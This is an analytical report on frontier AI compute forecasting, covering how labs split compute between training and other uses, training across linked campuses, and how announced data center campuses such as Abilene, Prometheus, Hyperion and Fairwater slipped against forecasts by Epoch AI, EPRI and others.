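If OpenAI's even split for 2025 and its 10 percent for 2024 held in the same year, all of that year's final runs would use about 5 percent of its chip-hours. A single run could use a larger share of the chips for part of the year. If a lab put its whole annual budget for final runs into one 120-day run, that run would use about 15 percent of the fleet while it lasted. The table applies this to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, assuming 40 percent utilization and, generously, that chips at different sites can work together without loss.

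| What the run gets | Share of the fleet | FLOP in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 100% | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| All R&D chips, with other research paused | 50% | 7 × 10^27 |
| A year's budget for final runs | 15% | 2 × 10^27 |

A lab could do the run in the middle row without turning users away, but it would have to stop its experiments for four months, which would put it at a serious disadvantage to competitors still running theirs.

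More recent evidence on these shares is thin. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of R&D compute in one week of July, and research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. Neither figure separates final runs from experiments. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, estimated from hardware costs and prices in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* that Anthropic was using about 0.5 to 1 gigawatt for inference for paying customers in 2026. An internal OpenAI memo, cited by Epoch AI, put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That total has grown a good deal since,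 so even 1 gigawatt may be well under half of it.

Forecasts of the split don't give training runs a large share either. For a leading company in 2027, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, assigns 35 percent of compute to research experiments, 20 percent to synthetic data, and 5 to 10 percent to running the AI systems that do the research. That leaves about 20 percent each for training runs and for serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a proposed disclosure rule with a hypothetical company that uses 19 percent of its compute for customers and 64 percent for research that makes AI more capable. Another 7 percent is idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

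### Can one run span several campuses?

Nesov made a related argument in October 2025, soon after OpenAI and Nvidia announced their 10-gigawatt deal. Another forecaster had predicted that a 10-gigawatt OpenAI cluster would be operating around 2027 or 2028. Nesov replied that no such cluster was planned, and that the gigawatts in the deal could be anywhere in OpenAI's data centers and would not form one training system. Nesov also argued that most of the new sites would not train frontier models, because OpenAI was starting to build its own inference capacity. The forecaster withdrew the prediction.

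Nesov also argued that a company planning a 5-gigawatt training run would want a 5-gigawatt campus, because a single site leaves it free to train in whatever way turns out to work best. OpenAI was choosing several smaller sites, and Nesov took this as a sign that it had no such plans, at least for pretraining. He therefore expected the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 to draw about 2 gigawatts. The campuses mostly fit this estimate. Shackelford should reach about that size, though Meta's undated ambition for Hyperion is much larger.

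A company can link its campuses to train one model. In ordinary pretraining, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, and average them before continuing. Splitting the work between two cities means sending those gradients over long-distance fibre once per step, fast enough that the chips don't sit idle.

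Nesov estimated what this would take for a very large model in 2028, with 80 terabytes of parameters and therefore at least 80 terabytes of gradients. A 2-gigawatt system might finish a step in 2.7 seconds. Sending 80 terabytes in another 2.7 seconds requires about 240 terabits per second, or up to eight times as much if the gradients use a more precise number format. One pair of optical fibres can carry 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the link would need between 4 and 70 pairs. Cables over land hold hundreds of pairs. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. But if the chips spend as long exchanging gradients as calculating them, utilization falls by half. The lab can avoid some of this loss by processing more text per step, but beyond a certain point that makes each token less useful for training.

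On these numbers, pretraining across campuses is feasible with existing methods, and the harder part is getting the fibre in time. An established cloud company that builds near its older data centers has an advantage in getting it. Reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth because most of its chips generate attempts at tasks, and they only have to send back the results and receive an updated model from time to time.

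Labs have already trained single models across several data centers. Google did so in 2023 with the largest Gemini 1.0 model, according to its technical report. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its staff said they had pretrained the model across multiple data centers at once. Neither company published how far apart the sites were or how much utilization it lost. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and a new one in Atlanta, so that the two could share training jobs. This is weaker evidence than a finished run because Microsoft announced a capability.

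A forecaster should therefore not treat the largest single campus as a firm limit in 2030. Linking sites can raise the limit, but only up to the developer's total compute. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers and joined every chip it used at the end of 2025 into one system, it would have had only about 2.4 times the compute of New Carlisle alone.

### The run a lab could do and the run it chooses

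A campus with one gigawatt of IT power and chips like Abilene's could deliver about 10^28 FLOP in 120 days at 40 percent utilization. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of that total. The campus could deliver 10^26 FLOP in a little over a day.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is also small when measured by cost. At the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining at the Chinese companies, it costs between about $120 million and $560 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a run of that size would have used 1 to 6 percent of the quarter's bill. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost, but not by enough to make money the reason most of these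 runs stayed small.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Mollick's note at the time.

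Nesov's own estimates show how large the error could be. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Kaplan's post, he wrote in the thread that backslashN started that he had halved his hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s, and he guessed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit.

Labs have several reasons to train below their limit. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and some of his data support this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its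 reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but a lab that can gain this much after pretraining has less reason to make the pretraining run as big as possible. Bigger models are also more expensive to serve. Nesov argued in 2025 that the cost of inference was still keeping labs from releasing models as large as their 2024 hardware could train.

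OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Until then, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

Kaplan's figure covers only most of the year's models, so it should not be used to estimate the largest run. In his December comments, Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models. He guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger pretraining run that Anthropic had delayed until January 2027 as one of its voluntary steps to slow AI development. If he is right, a gigawatt campus could supply about 7 times as much compute in 120 days as Anthropic chooses to use, rather than more than 30 times as much. Other labs may choose larger runs than Anthropic. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but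 he acknowledged that it can't see their data.

The gap can also close faster than anyone can build a campus, because a lab that decides a much larger run is worthwhile can move chips it already has from experiments to training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute because OpenAI's supply of chips was growing much faster than the size of its runs, which left room for a larger one.

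## How did forecasters use the announcements?

Most published forecasts estimate the largest training run a company could do rather than the one it would choose. Forecasters use announced campuses and deals in different ways. Some extrapolate a trend and cite the announcements as evidence that it can continue. Vladimir Nesov used OpenAI's announcements as a ceiling on what the company would build. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has estimated when each phase of each campus will open.

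### The baseline before the announcements

In August 2024, five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The paper concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, which is the size they would reach if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also looked for anything that could stop this growth earlier, such as a shortage of power, chips or data, and expected power to run short first.

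The forecasters estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 27 megawatts of installed capacity. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

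The researchers thought a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. They based the low end on Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They based the high end on press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were tentatively planning a campus called Stargate, which would open in 2028 and might reach 5 gigawatts by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, had said that 1-gigawatt sites existed but a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find.

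That 5-gigawatt campus was only a rumour, and a year later Epoch AI listed it as possibly cancelled. The name Stargate passed to OpenAI's programme of many separate sites. The forecast didn't depend entirely on the campus, because a company could also link data centers in different places. To estimate how much power a linked training run could use, the researchers projected 90 gigawatts of US data center capacity in 2030 and subtracted 60 for uses other than AI. They gave the leading company a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and assumed that it could put 80 percent of its share into one training run, which came to about 8 gigawatts. Their full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts.

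The 80 percent is hard to reconcile with later evidence that OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for all of its research and development. The researchers' estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a 5-gigawatt campus also depends on a run of more than 300 days. In 120 days, the same campus could do at most 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

### Starting from chips and money

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, starts from chip production. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from about 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027, with chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and production growing by a factor of 1.65. The main limits on production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to the processor. Dean assigned each of the two or three largest users 15 to 20 percent of the stock,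 or 15 to 20 million H100e, and put the leading company's power use at about 10 gigawatts.

That total does not depend on announced campuses, but Dean did use companies' announced spending plans to divide the new chips of 2025 among their buyers. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for the year. Dean assumed that 70 percent would go to servers and divided the resulting $56 billion by about $23,000 per H100e, which gave 2.4 million H100e. For xAI, Dean treated all of the announced $30 billion as server spending and got 1.3 million H100e.

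The part of the forecast based on chip supply has been more accurate than the xAI estimate. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold. For xAI, the forecast implies about 1.5 million H100e by then, including the 200,000 bought in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the company was using 615,000. xAI may have bought some chips that were not yet running, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 900,000.

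Dean's 2027 figure for the leading company also assumes that the company's share of the world's chips rises. Its compute grows 40-fold from December 2024, and the rising share accounts for a factor of about 4. Epoch AI points out that once the share stops rising, scaling can continue only if the whole buildout accelerates, when AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Dean also assigns only about 20 percent of the leader's compute to training runs, so 15 to 20 million H100e would leave 3 to 4 million for them. One run using all of those for 120 days at 40 percent utilization would total about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

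In July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) published a much larger estimate for the same date in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They estimated that a US national project could do a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. They were not predicting that such a project would happen.

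They made the estimate in two ways. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue instead gave about 27 million H100e in the United States, which they put at 3 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period. (At 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, it comes to about 1.8 × 10^29.)

Berg and Ho used announcements to assess whether those chips could get 7.4 gigawatts in one place. One option was to expand projects already under way. They took planned capacity as 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 at Homer City, Pennsylvania, but warned that the plans were unclear and changing. Expanding a site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity at Abilene or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's at Homer City. Another option was to use the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that developers already planned to install in 2027.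 Berg and Ho cited the first Colossus, which xAI built in just over four months, as evidence that chip clusters can be built quickly, but they did not expect power plants to be built as fast.

The calculation counts both sites at their full planned capacity, with no discount for delay. That is easier to defend for an emergency project that can seize power from nearby plants than for a private company. Pooling affects the result more, since Berg and Ho estimate that it alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. A forecast of what one company can do should therefore use neither their 2 × 10^29 FLOP figure nor their date.

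### The trend in power

Epoch AI also prepared *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025) for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. The report forecasts that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 by 2030. These figures are peak facility power, so about 3 of 4 gigawatts would go to the hardware.

The forecast divides the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in run length:

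growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The researchers assumed that each year compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 (with a range of 3.6 to 4.9), efficiency by 1.33 to 1.52, and run length by 1.1 to 1.2. They drew random values from these ranges and combined them to estimate growth in power. The median estimate was 2.6 times a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2.2 and 2.9. Their trend line stood at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025, so growth at those two percentiles would bring it to 4 or 16 gigawatts by the start of 2030.

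The starting point strongly affects the result. xAI used about 150 megawatts to train Grok 3, nearly twice the trend line, and growth from that level would give about 8 to 31 gigawatts. An extrapolation from Epoch AI's older data on supercomputers had power doubling every year, a slower rate, but still reached 9 gigawatts for the largest system in 2030, according to a summary that Human Progress quotes. Five doublings from the 300 megawatts at Colossus in 2025 give about the same result.

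None of these growth rates comes from an announcement. The researchers collected the companies' plans in an appendix as independent evidence for the trend, and concluded that multi-gigawatt runs by 2030 looked credible. Epoch AI wrote in its summary of the report that announced plans fit the low end of the 4-to-16 range and that the high end might not be feasible. The researchers had not modelled in detail whether anyone could supply the power.

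Even the low end has less support than this suggests. Four entries in the appendix reach 4 gigawatts or more, and none combines that size with a firm plan and a date by 2030:

- Meta's Hyperion could grow to 5 gigawatts, but only its first 2 had a date.
- A Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates could also reach 5, on an unknown timeline.
- The Microsoft and OpenAI campus from the 2024 rumours appears as "tentative, possibly canceled".
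- Anthropic had predicted that frontier training would need 5 gigawatts across linked sites by 2027, without a concrete plan to build them.

The plans also depend partly on the trend, because a company that expects training runs to keep growing will plan its campuses for that growth. The plans and the trend could therefore lead to similar forecasts that are both wrong.

The report does use announced spending to estimate total AI capacity, as opposed to the size of a single run. It estimates that the $371 billion that large cloud companies were expected to invest in 2025 could pay for about 10 gigawatts. If spending kept growing by 40 percent a year, the world would have about 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. At the 5 percent growth that Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, it would have about 60. The announcements cover only the first year of that period, so most of the difference between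 the two estimates comes from an assumption about later spending.

### The deals as a ceiling

In October 2025, Nesov drew a different conclusion from similar announcements. OpenAI's September list of Stargate sites came to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Nesov treated these totals as a soft upper bound on what would get built, because OpenAI would need to keep growing to pay for the sites.

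Nesov compared the bound with the largest training systems of previous years. Counting the whole site, these drew about 22 megawatts in 2022, 150 in 2024 and 900 in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase every two years. On that trend, a system in 2028 would draw about 5 gigawatts. But OpenAI planned only 7 gigawatts for all purposes, so Nesov estimated about 2 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028.

Power would then grow about 2.2-fold in two years instead of sixfold. If chips also became 1.4 times as efficient each year, the compute of the largest system would grow a little over fourfold, compared with twelvefold on Nesov's trend. Users might not notice the slowdown until 2028 or 2029, since labs can take years to release models that make full use of their hardware.

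One reader objected that the companies had already committed the $400 billion and that OpenAI reportedly planned to go beyond it. The second point matters more for a forecast, because a list of planned sites limits capacity only for as long as a new site takes to build. Epoch AI later found that large campuses had taken, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. A site still unannounced in October 2025 could therefore open before the end of 2028, and there is time for many more before 2030. Nesov's ceiling is therefore strong evidence about 2027, weaker evidence about 2028 and almost no evidence about 2030.

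Nesov and EPRI differ less about 2028 than their conclusions suggest. Nesov's slowdown to 2 gigawatts is at the top of EPRI's range of 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028, because EPRI started from a lower base. They diverge after that, since EPRI's growth rates imply 2 to 6 gigawatts by the start of 2029 and a system that stayed at 2 would be at the bottom of that range.

### From headlines to satellite images

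Epoch AI's earlier database of chip clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports. Epoch AI listed a data center at Neom, Saudi Arabia, at the full 1,500 megawatts with a planned date of 2031, although the news report it quoted gave a date only for the first 300 megawatts. It described its computing power figure for Meta's Louisiana campus as "a very rough estimate based on stated power capacity".

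The method changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a database of 13 large US sites based on satellite images and permits. The sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15 percent of all those delivered worldwide.

The new database also split each campus into phases. A list of announcements would give Hyperion one capacity figure and one date, but the database counted no capacity there until the first phase opened, which Epoch AI then expected in January 2028. Hyperion's completion date was unclear. For Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the database gave March 2026 for the first phase and September 2027 for completion. Epoch AI noted that companies often leave intermediate dates out of their announcements.

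Satellite images show only construction that has already started, so for later phases the researchers still relied partly on the schedules companies gave in their permit applications. In the early projections, five campuses would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026, though Microsoft's Fayetteville site was borderline. Epoch AI has since moved several of its dates.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* used these projections to conclude that single sites could support fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another two years. xAI had trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e, so two years of fivefold growth would require 25 times as many, or 2.5 million. Epoch AI expected Fairwater to have about 5 million, so companies would probably not have to spread their largest runs over several sites.

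The factor-of-two margin depends on how many chips xAI used to train Grok 4 and on how long future training runs last. EPRI's report notes that Colossus had doubled to 200,000 chips and that it is unclear how many of them were running during the training. If all 200,000 were, the requirement would be 5 million H100e and there would be no margin. But longer runs need fewer chips, so if run length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the original requirement would fall from 2.5 million to about 1.3 million.

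The conclusion also depended heavily on Fairwater being finished on time, but by September 2026 Epoch AI expected the campus to reach full size only in May 2028. The argument also does not extend to 2030. Two more years of fivefold growth would require over 60 million H100e at one site, more than ten times the size of any site in the database.

### The doubling times and the plateau

By mid-2026, enough large campuses were running for Epoch AI to measure their growth without using announcements. In June, it fitted an exponential curve to ten successive records for the largest data center by computing capacity, starting in August 2024. The record had doubled every 7 months, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year.

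The series has only ten points, and each is an estimate. The researchers think that four times out of five, the true capacity of a record site is within a factor of 1.3 of their figure, and the true date within three months. They randomly varied the data 1,000 times and refitted the curve each time. The middle 90 percent of the growth estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, so the data are compatible with growth well below the trend in training compute or slightly above it.

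In September, Epoch AI published the same kind of estimate for IT power. The record had doubled every 10 months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, from 237 megawatts at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, the same yearly gain in chip efficiency that Epoch AI had found separately, so the two estimates are consistent.

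Both doubling times describe past growth. In June, Epoch AI warned of a plateau, expecting no site with meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that the record would rise from 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 2 million at Google's Goodnight campus in Texas in October 2027. At the earlier pace, capacity would have grown more than fourfold in those 15 months.

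Epoch AI then expected growth to return to the trend, with 3.5 million H100e at the Cedar Rapids campus in Iowa in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. The recovery would still be partial, since the fitted curve reaches about 5 million by January 2028. Epoch AI has since cut its Cedar Rapids projection to 2.3 million, but the plateau would be shorter if Colossus 2 grows to 1.8 million in early 2027.

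The September projections for power show a longer slowdown. The last column of the table gives the IT power that a 10-month doubling time would produce, starting from Colossus 2 in June 2026.

| Date | Largest site | Projected IT power (MW) | At a 10-month doubling time (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,300 |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 1,700 |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | 1,676 | 3,400 |
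| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 | 4,100 |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 4,600 |

New Carlisle set the first of these records as projected, ranking first in Epoch AI's November list with 1,037 megawatts. But by May 2028, the largest site would have only half the power the trend implies. The projected doubling time from June 2026 to that date is about 18 months. With cooling and other overheads, Fairwater's 2,263 megawatts would be about 3 gigawatts, which is closer to Nesov's 2 gigawatts than to the 5 on his trend.

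An unknown site could still break the plateau. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, but in June its database covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September it covered 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 99 sites. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could plausibly set a record and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the 7-month trend through 2028.

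Epoch AI's June projection stops in April 2028. Extending the two trends to January 2030 would put about 70 million H100e and 18 gigawatts of IT power on one campus. EPRI's report described 50 gigawatts as plausible for all AI in the United States by then, so one site would need more than a third of the national total. Forecasters can use the doubling times to check projections for 2027 and 2028, but they are a poor basis for a 2030 estimate.

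### Who applied a discount?

The table compares how each forecast uses the announcements and what it allows for delay or cancellation. Only one, from EPRI in 2026, applies explicit discounts. A discount is the number a forecaster multiplies announced capacity by to get the capacity expected at a given date.

| Forecast | Use of the announcements | Allowance for delay or cancellation |
|---|---|---|
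| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Evidence that large campuses are feasible | A wide range, but no factor |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Spending plans divide new chips among buyers | None |
| Berg and Ho, July 2025 | Planned capacity at two sites as a starting point | None |
| EPRI, August 2025 | Evidence that the trend is credible | Doubtful projects labelled, but no factor |
| Nesov, October 2025 | Ceiling on what gets built | Total treated as a maximum, but no factor |
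| Epoch AI, from November 2025 | Site-by-site estimates | Its own date for each phase, but no general factor |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Sum of projects by stage | Explicit factors for each stage |

AI 2027 comes closest to taking announcements at face value, along with Berg and Ho. The 2024 Epoch AI study discounted projected capacity, using shares of 80 percent and one-third to allow for other uses and other companies, but it assumed that the capacity would arrive on time.

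The site-by-site method reduces the need for a general discount, since each date already reflects construction progress and permits. But Epoch AI writes that new sites are more likely to open late than early, and its projected dates include no general correction for this. A forecaster who takes those dates as central estimates will probably expect capacity too soon.

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), which covers all US data centers, gives explicit factors for how much capacity to count at each stage of development. Its medium scenario for 2030 counts all capacity under construction, 75 percent of capacity in advanced planning and 10 percent in early planning, which results in data centers using 13 percent of US electricity. The low scenario counts most of the capacity under construction and 25 percent of that in advanced planning, which results in 9 percent.

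Suppose a company has announced 10 gigawatts, with 3 under construction, 4 in advanced planning and 3 in early planning. The medium factors reduce this to 3 + 3 + 0.3, or 6.3 gigawatts. EPRI chose the factors to define scenarios and did not measure them from past projects, so they illustrate how to discount by stage but don't establish how large the discount should be.

Factors like these also work better for a national total than for a single training run. If a 2-gigawatt campus has a 75 percent chance of opening by 2030, it adds 1.5 gigawatts to the expected total, but a lab planning to train there will have either 2 gigawatts or none. If the campus isn't ready, the lab can use its next largest site, so anyone forecasting the largest run also has to consider how big that site is and whether the same problem would delay both.

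## How late do announced campuses arrive?

EPRI's factors estimate how likely a project is to open by 2030, but a forecaster also needs to know how late it will be. Slippage is the time between the date first given for reaching a capacity and the date that capacity is operational, meaning that installed and working hardware can draw that much power.

The table separates the companies' own dates for five campuses from Epoch AI's outside estimates, because a company can miss only a date it has given. The estimates may move because a building is late, because the company changed its plans or because Epoch AI found a mistake. The earlier estimates come mainly from Epoch AI's first published projections and from the data behind the growth trend it fitted in June 2026. Megawatts are IT power unless marked as facility power.

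| Campus | Company's first date | Estimate, November 2025 | Estimate, April to June 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | 1 GW of facility power in July 2026 | Last two buildings in November 2026 | 824 MW since 1 November 2026; site complete |
| Prometheus | 1 GW in 2026 | 1 GW of facility power in May 2026 | 1.0 million H100e in October 2026 | 471 MW in early October 2026; 676 MW at the end of November; 1,022 MW in mid-2028 |
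| Hyperion | 2 GW by 2030, later with a start in 2028 | First phase in January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 | Not running; 1,117 MW at the end of 2028; 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 |
| New Carlisle | None | 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 | 0.8 million H100e in June 2026 | 1,037 MW since October 2026; 1,925 MW in March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First phase in early 2026 | First phase in March 2026; whole site in September 2027 | First building since April 2026; second in February 2027 | 369 MW running; 2,263 MW in May 2028 |

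### Missed dates and the word "operational"

Abilene missed its date. The Information reported that the site would reach 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the facility power of all eight buildings, in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that only four buildings were running at the end of June. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started on 1 November, about four months late, but Oracle gave no date for them in September.

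Epoch AI had also expected the buildings to open sooner. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images from 24 March, and Epoch AI had expected them to be running by 1 April. Three weeks after that date, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, the capacity of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May and, after a review, its date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

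The November date comes from comparing Building 8 with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI estimated that it would also take seven more months to finish. Epoch AI now thinks Building 3 took eight months, and by that comparison Building 8 would have opened in late November.

Microsoft came closer to its date. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* reported that the company planned to bring Fairwater online in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* counts the first building as online from 16 April, the date in a Microsoft post. According to Oladimeji (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated in April that the campus was going live ahead of schedule, but the company did not confirm until 23 June that its first data center there was operational.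 Microsoft was a few weeks late by the April date and a few months late by the June date.

The announcement could mislead a forecaster much more about size than about timing. In W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls the Fairwater data center "now fully operational". Epoch AI estimates that this data center is one building with 369 megawatts of IT power, or 16 percent of the planned campus. Anyone who took the statement to cover the whole campus would overcount its present capacity sixfold. Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site "operational" from the day it draws power, while others wait until the computing clusters are online.

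Epoch AI's date for the whole Fairwater campus slipped eight months, at least partly because Microsoft changed its plans. By May 2026, Microsoft had regraded the land northwest of the first two buildings for a new nine-building layout, and Epoch AI allows two years from then for construction.

Power supply plans aren't a reliable check on progress either. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load at the site in 2026, about three times what the one building in operation needs.

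Amazon gave no target date for its New Carlisle campus. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 626 megawatts of IT power in December 2025 and 910 in March 2026, so it probably passed 1 gigawatt of facility power in March, two months later than Epoch AI had first expected. A rough check gives the same month. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts the first seven buildings at about 525 megawatts, or 75 each, so the fourteenth would take the campus past 1 gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that this building opened in March.

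According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle had also passed 1 gigawatt of IT power by November, but this is less certain. A satellite image from June showed generators and cooling still under construction at the two newest buildings. Epoch AI had expected them to open that month. It now estimates October, based on its rule of thumb for how long buildings take to start operating after the roof is complete, plus four months.

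Company statements about Project Rainier don't settle how much of the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is running. On 29 October 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. Less than two weeks earlier, the head of Amazon's cloud business had said that only about half that number were in Indiana, so a forecaster who assigned all million to New Carlisle would have roughly doubled the campus's chip count.

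### Finished buildings can wait for power

In July 2025, Meta announced that Prometheus, a 1-gigawatt cluster, would come online in 2026. The following January, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported that Epoch AI projected more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026, a figure that probably refers to facility power. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at 471 megawatts of IT power and its completion in the third quarter of 2028.

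Part of the fall was a correction rather than a delay. In April, an industry expert told Epoch AI that it had wrongly counted five older data centers and a tent as part of the AI cluster. Removing them cut Epoch AI's estimate of the site's final computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

A larger problem was power. Meta can put up the site's tents quickly, but it supplies them from new gas plants nearby. Six tents share a plant called Socrates South. On 31 August, the company RAAD filmed them from a drone with an infrared camera. Four of the six tents, or 67 percent, had hot roof vents. The video also suggested that about 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts of turbines were operating. That is 69 percent of the turbine capacity, which is consistent with the share of tents that had hot vents.

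Farther north, twelve more tents looked complete from above, but each set of six needed its own gas plant, and neither plant was ready. RAAD's video from 19 August showed no turbines running at Socrates North. Epoch AI expects the last six tents to start only in July 2028, when a third plant, Socrates the Younger, is due.

Epoch AI's June data listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e at the end of May. The October timeline lists 419,000 for the same date, so an estimate of what is running today can be too high by a factor of 1.8. Prometheus accounts for two of the record-setting points in Epoch AI's June growth trend, but on the revised figures New Carlisle was larger on both dates. Removing them would probably change the trend little, because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 set records at around the same time.

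Whether Meta has missed its promise depends on whether it meant 1 gigawatt of IT power or of facility power, and on what counts as coming online. At the end of November, Epoch AI counted 676 megawatts of IT power at Prometheus. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 810 to 950 megawatts of facility power, just short of 1 gigawatt. On Epoch AI's schedule, the site would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2027, but 1 gigawatt of IT power only in July 2028. Meta could also argue that a cluster comes online when its first building starts, in which case Prometheus was early.

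At Hyperion, the wait for power may be much longer. In September 2026, satellite images showed three of the nine buildings complete, with their cooling almost fully installed. Epoch AI normally expects a building to start about 150 days after its roof is finished. By that rule, the first two buildings, whose roofs were finished by April, would have started by September 2026. But Epoch AI expects all nine to start at the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to have two gas plants totaling 1,508 megawatts running beside the campus. A third plant is due in 2029.

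The first phase has therefore moved from January 2028 to the end of that year. Meta could start some buildings sooner if it used temporary power or power from the existing grid.

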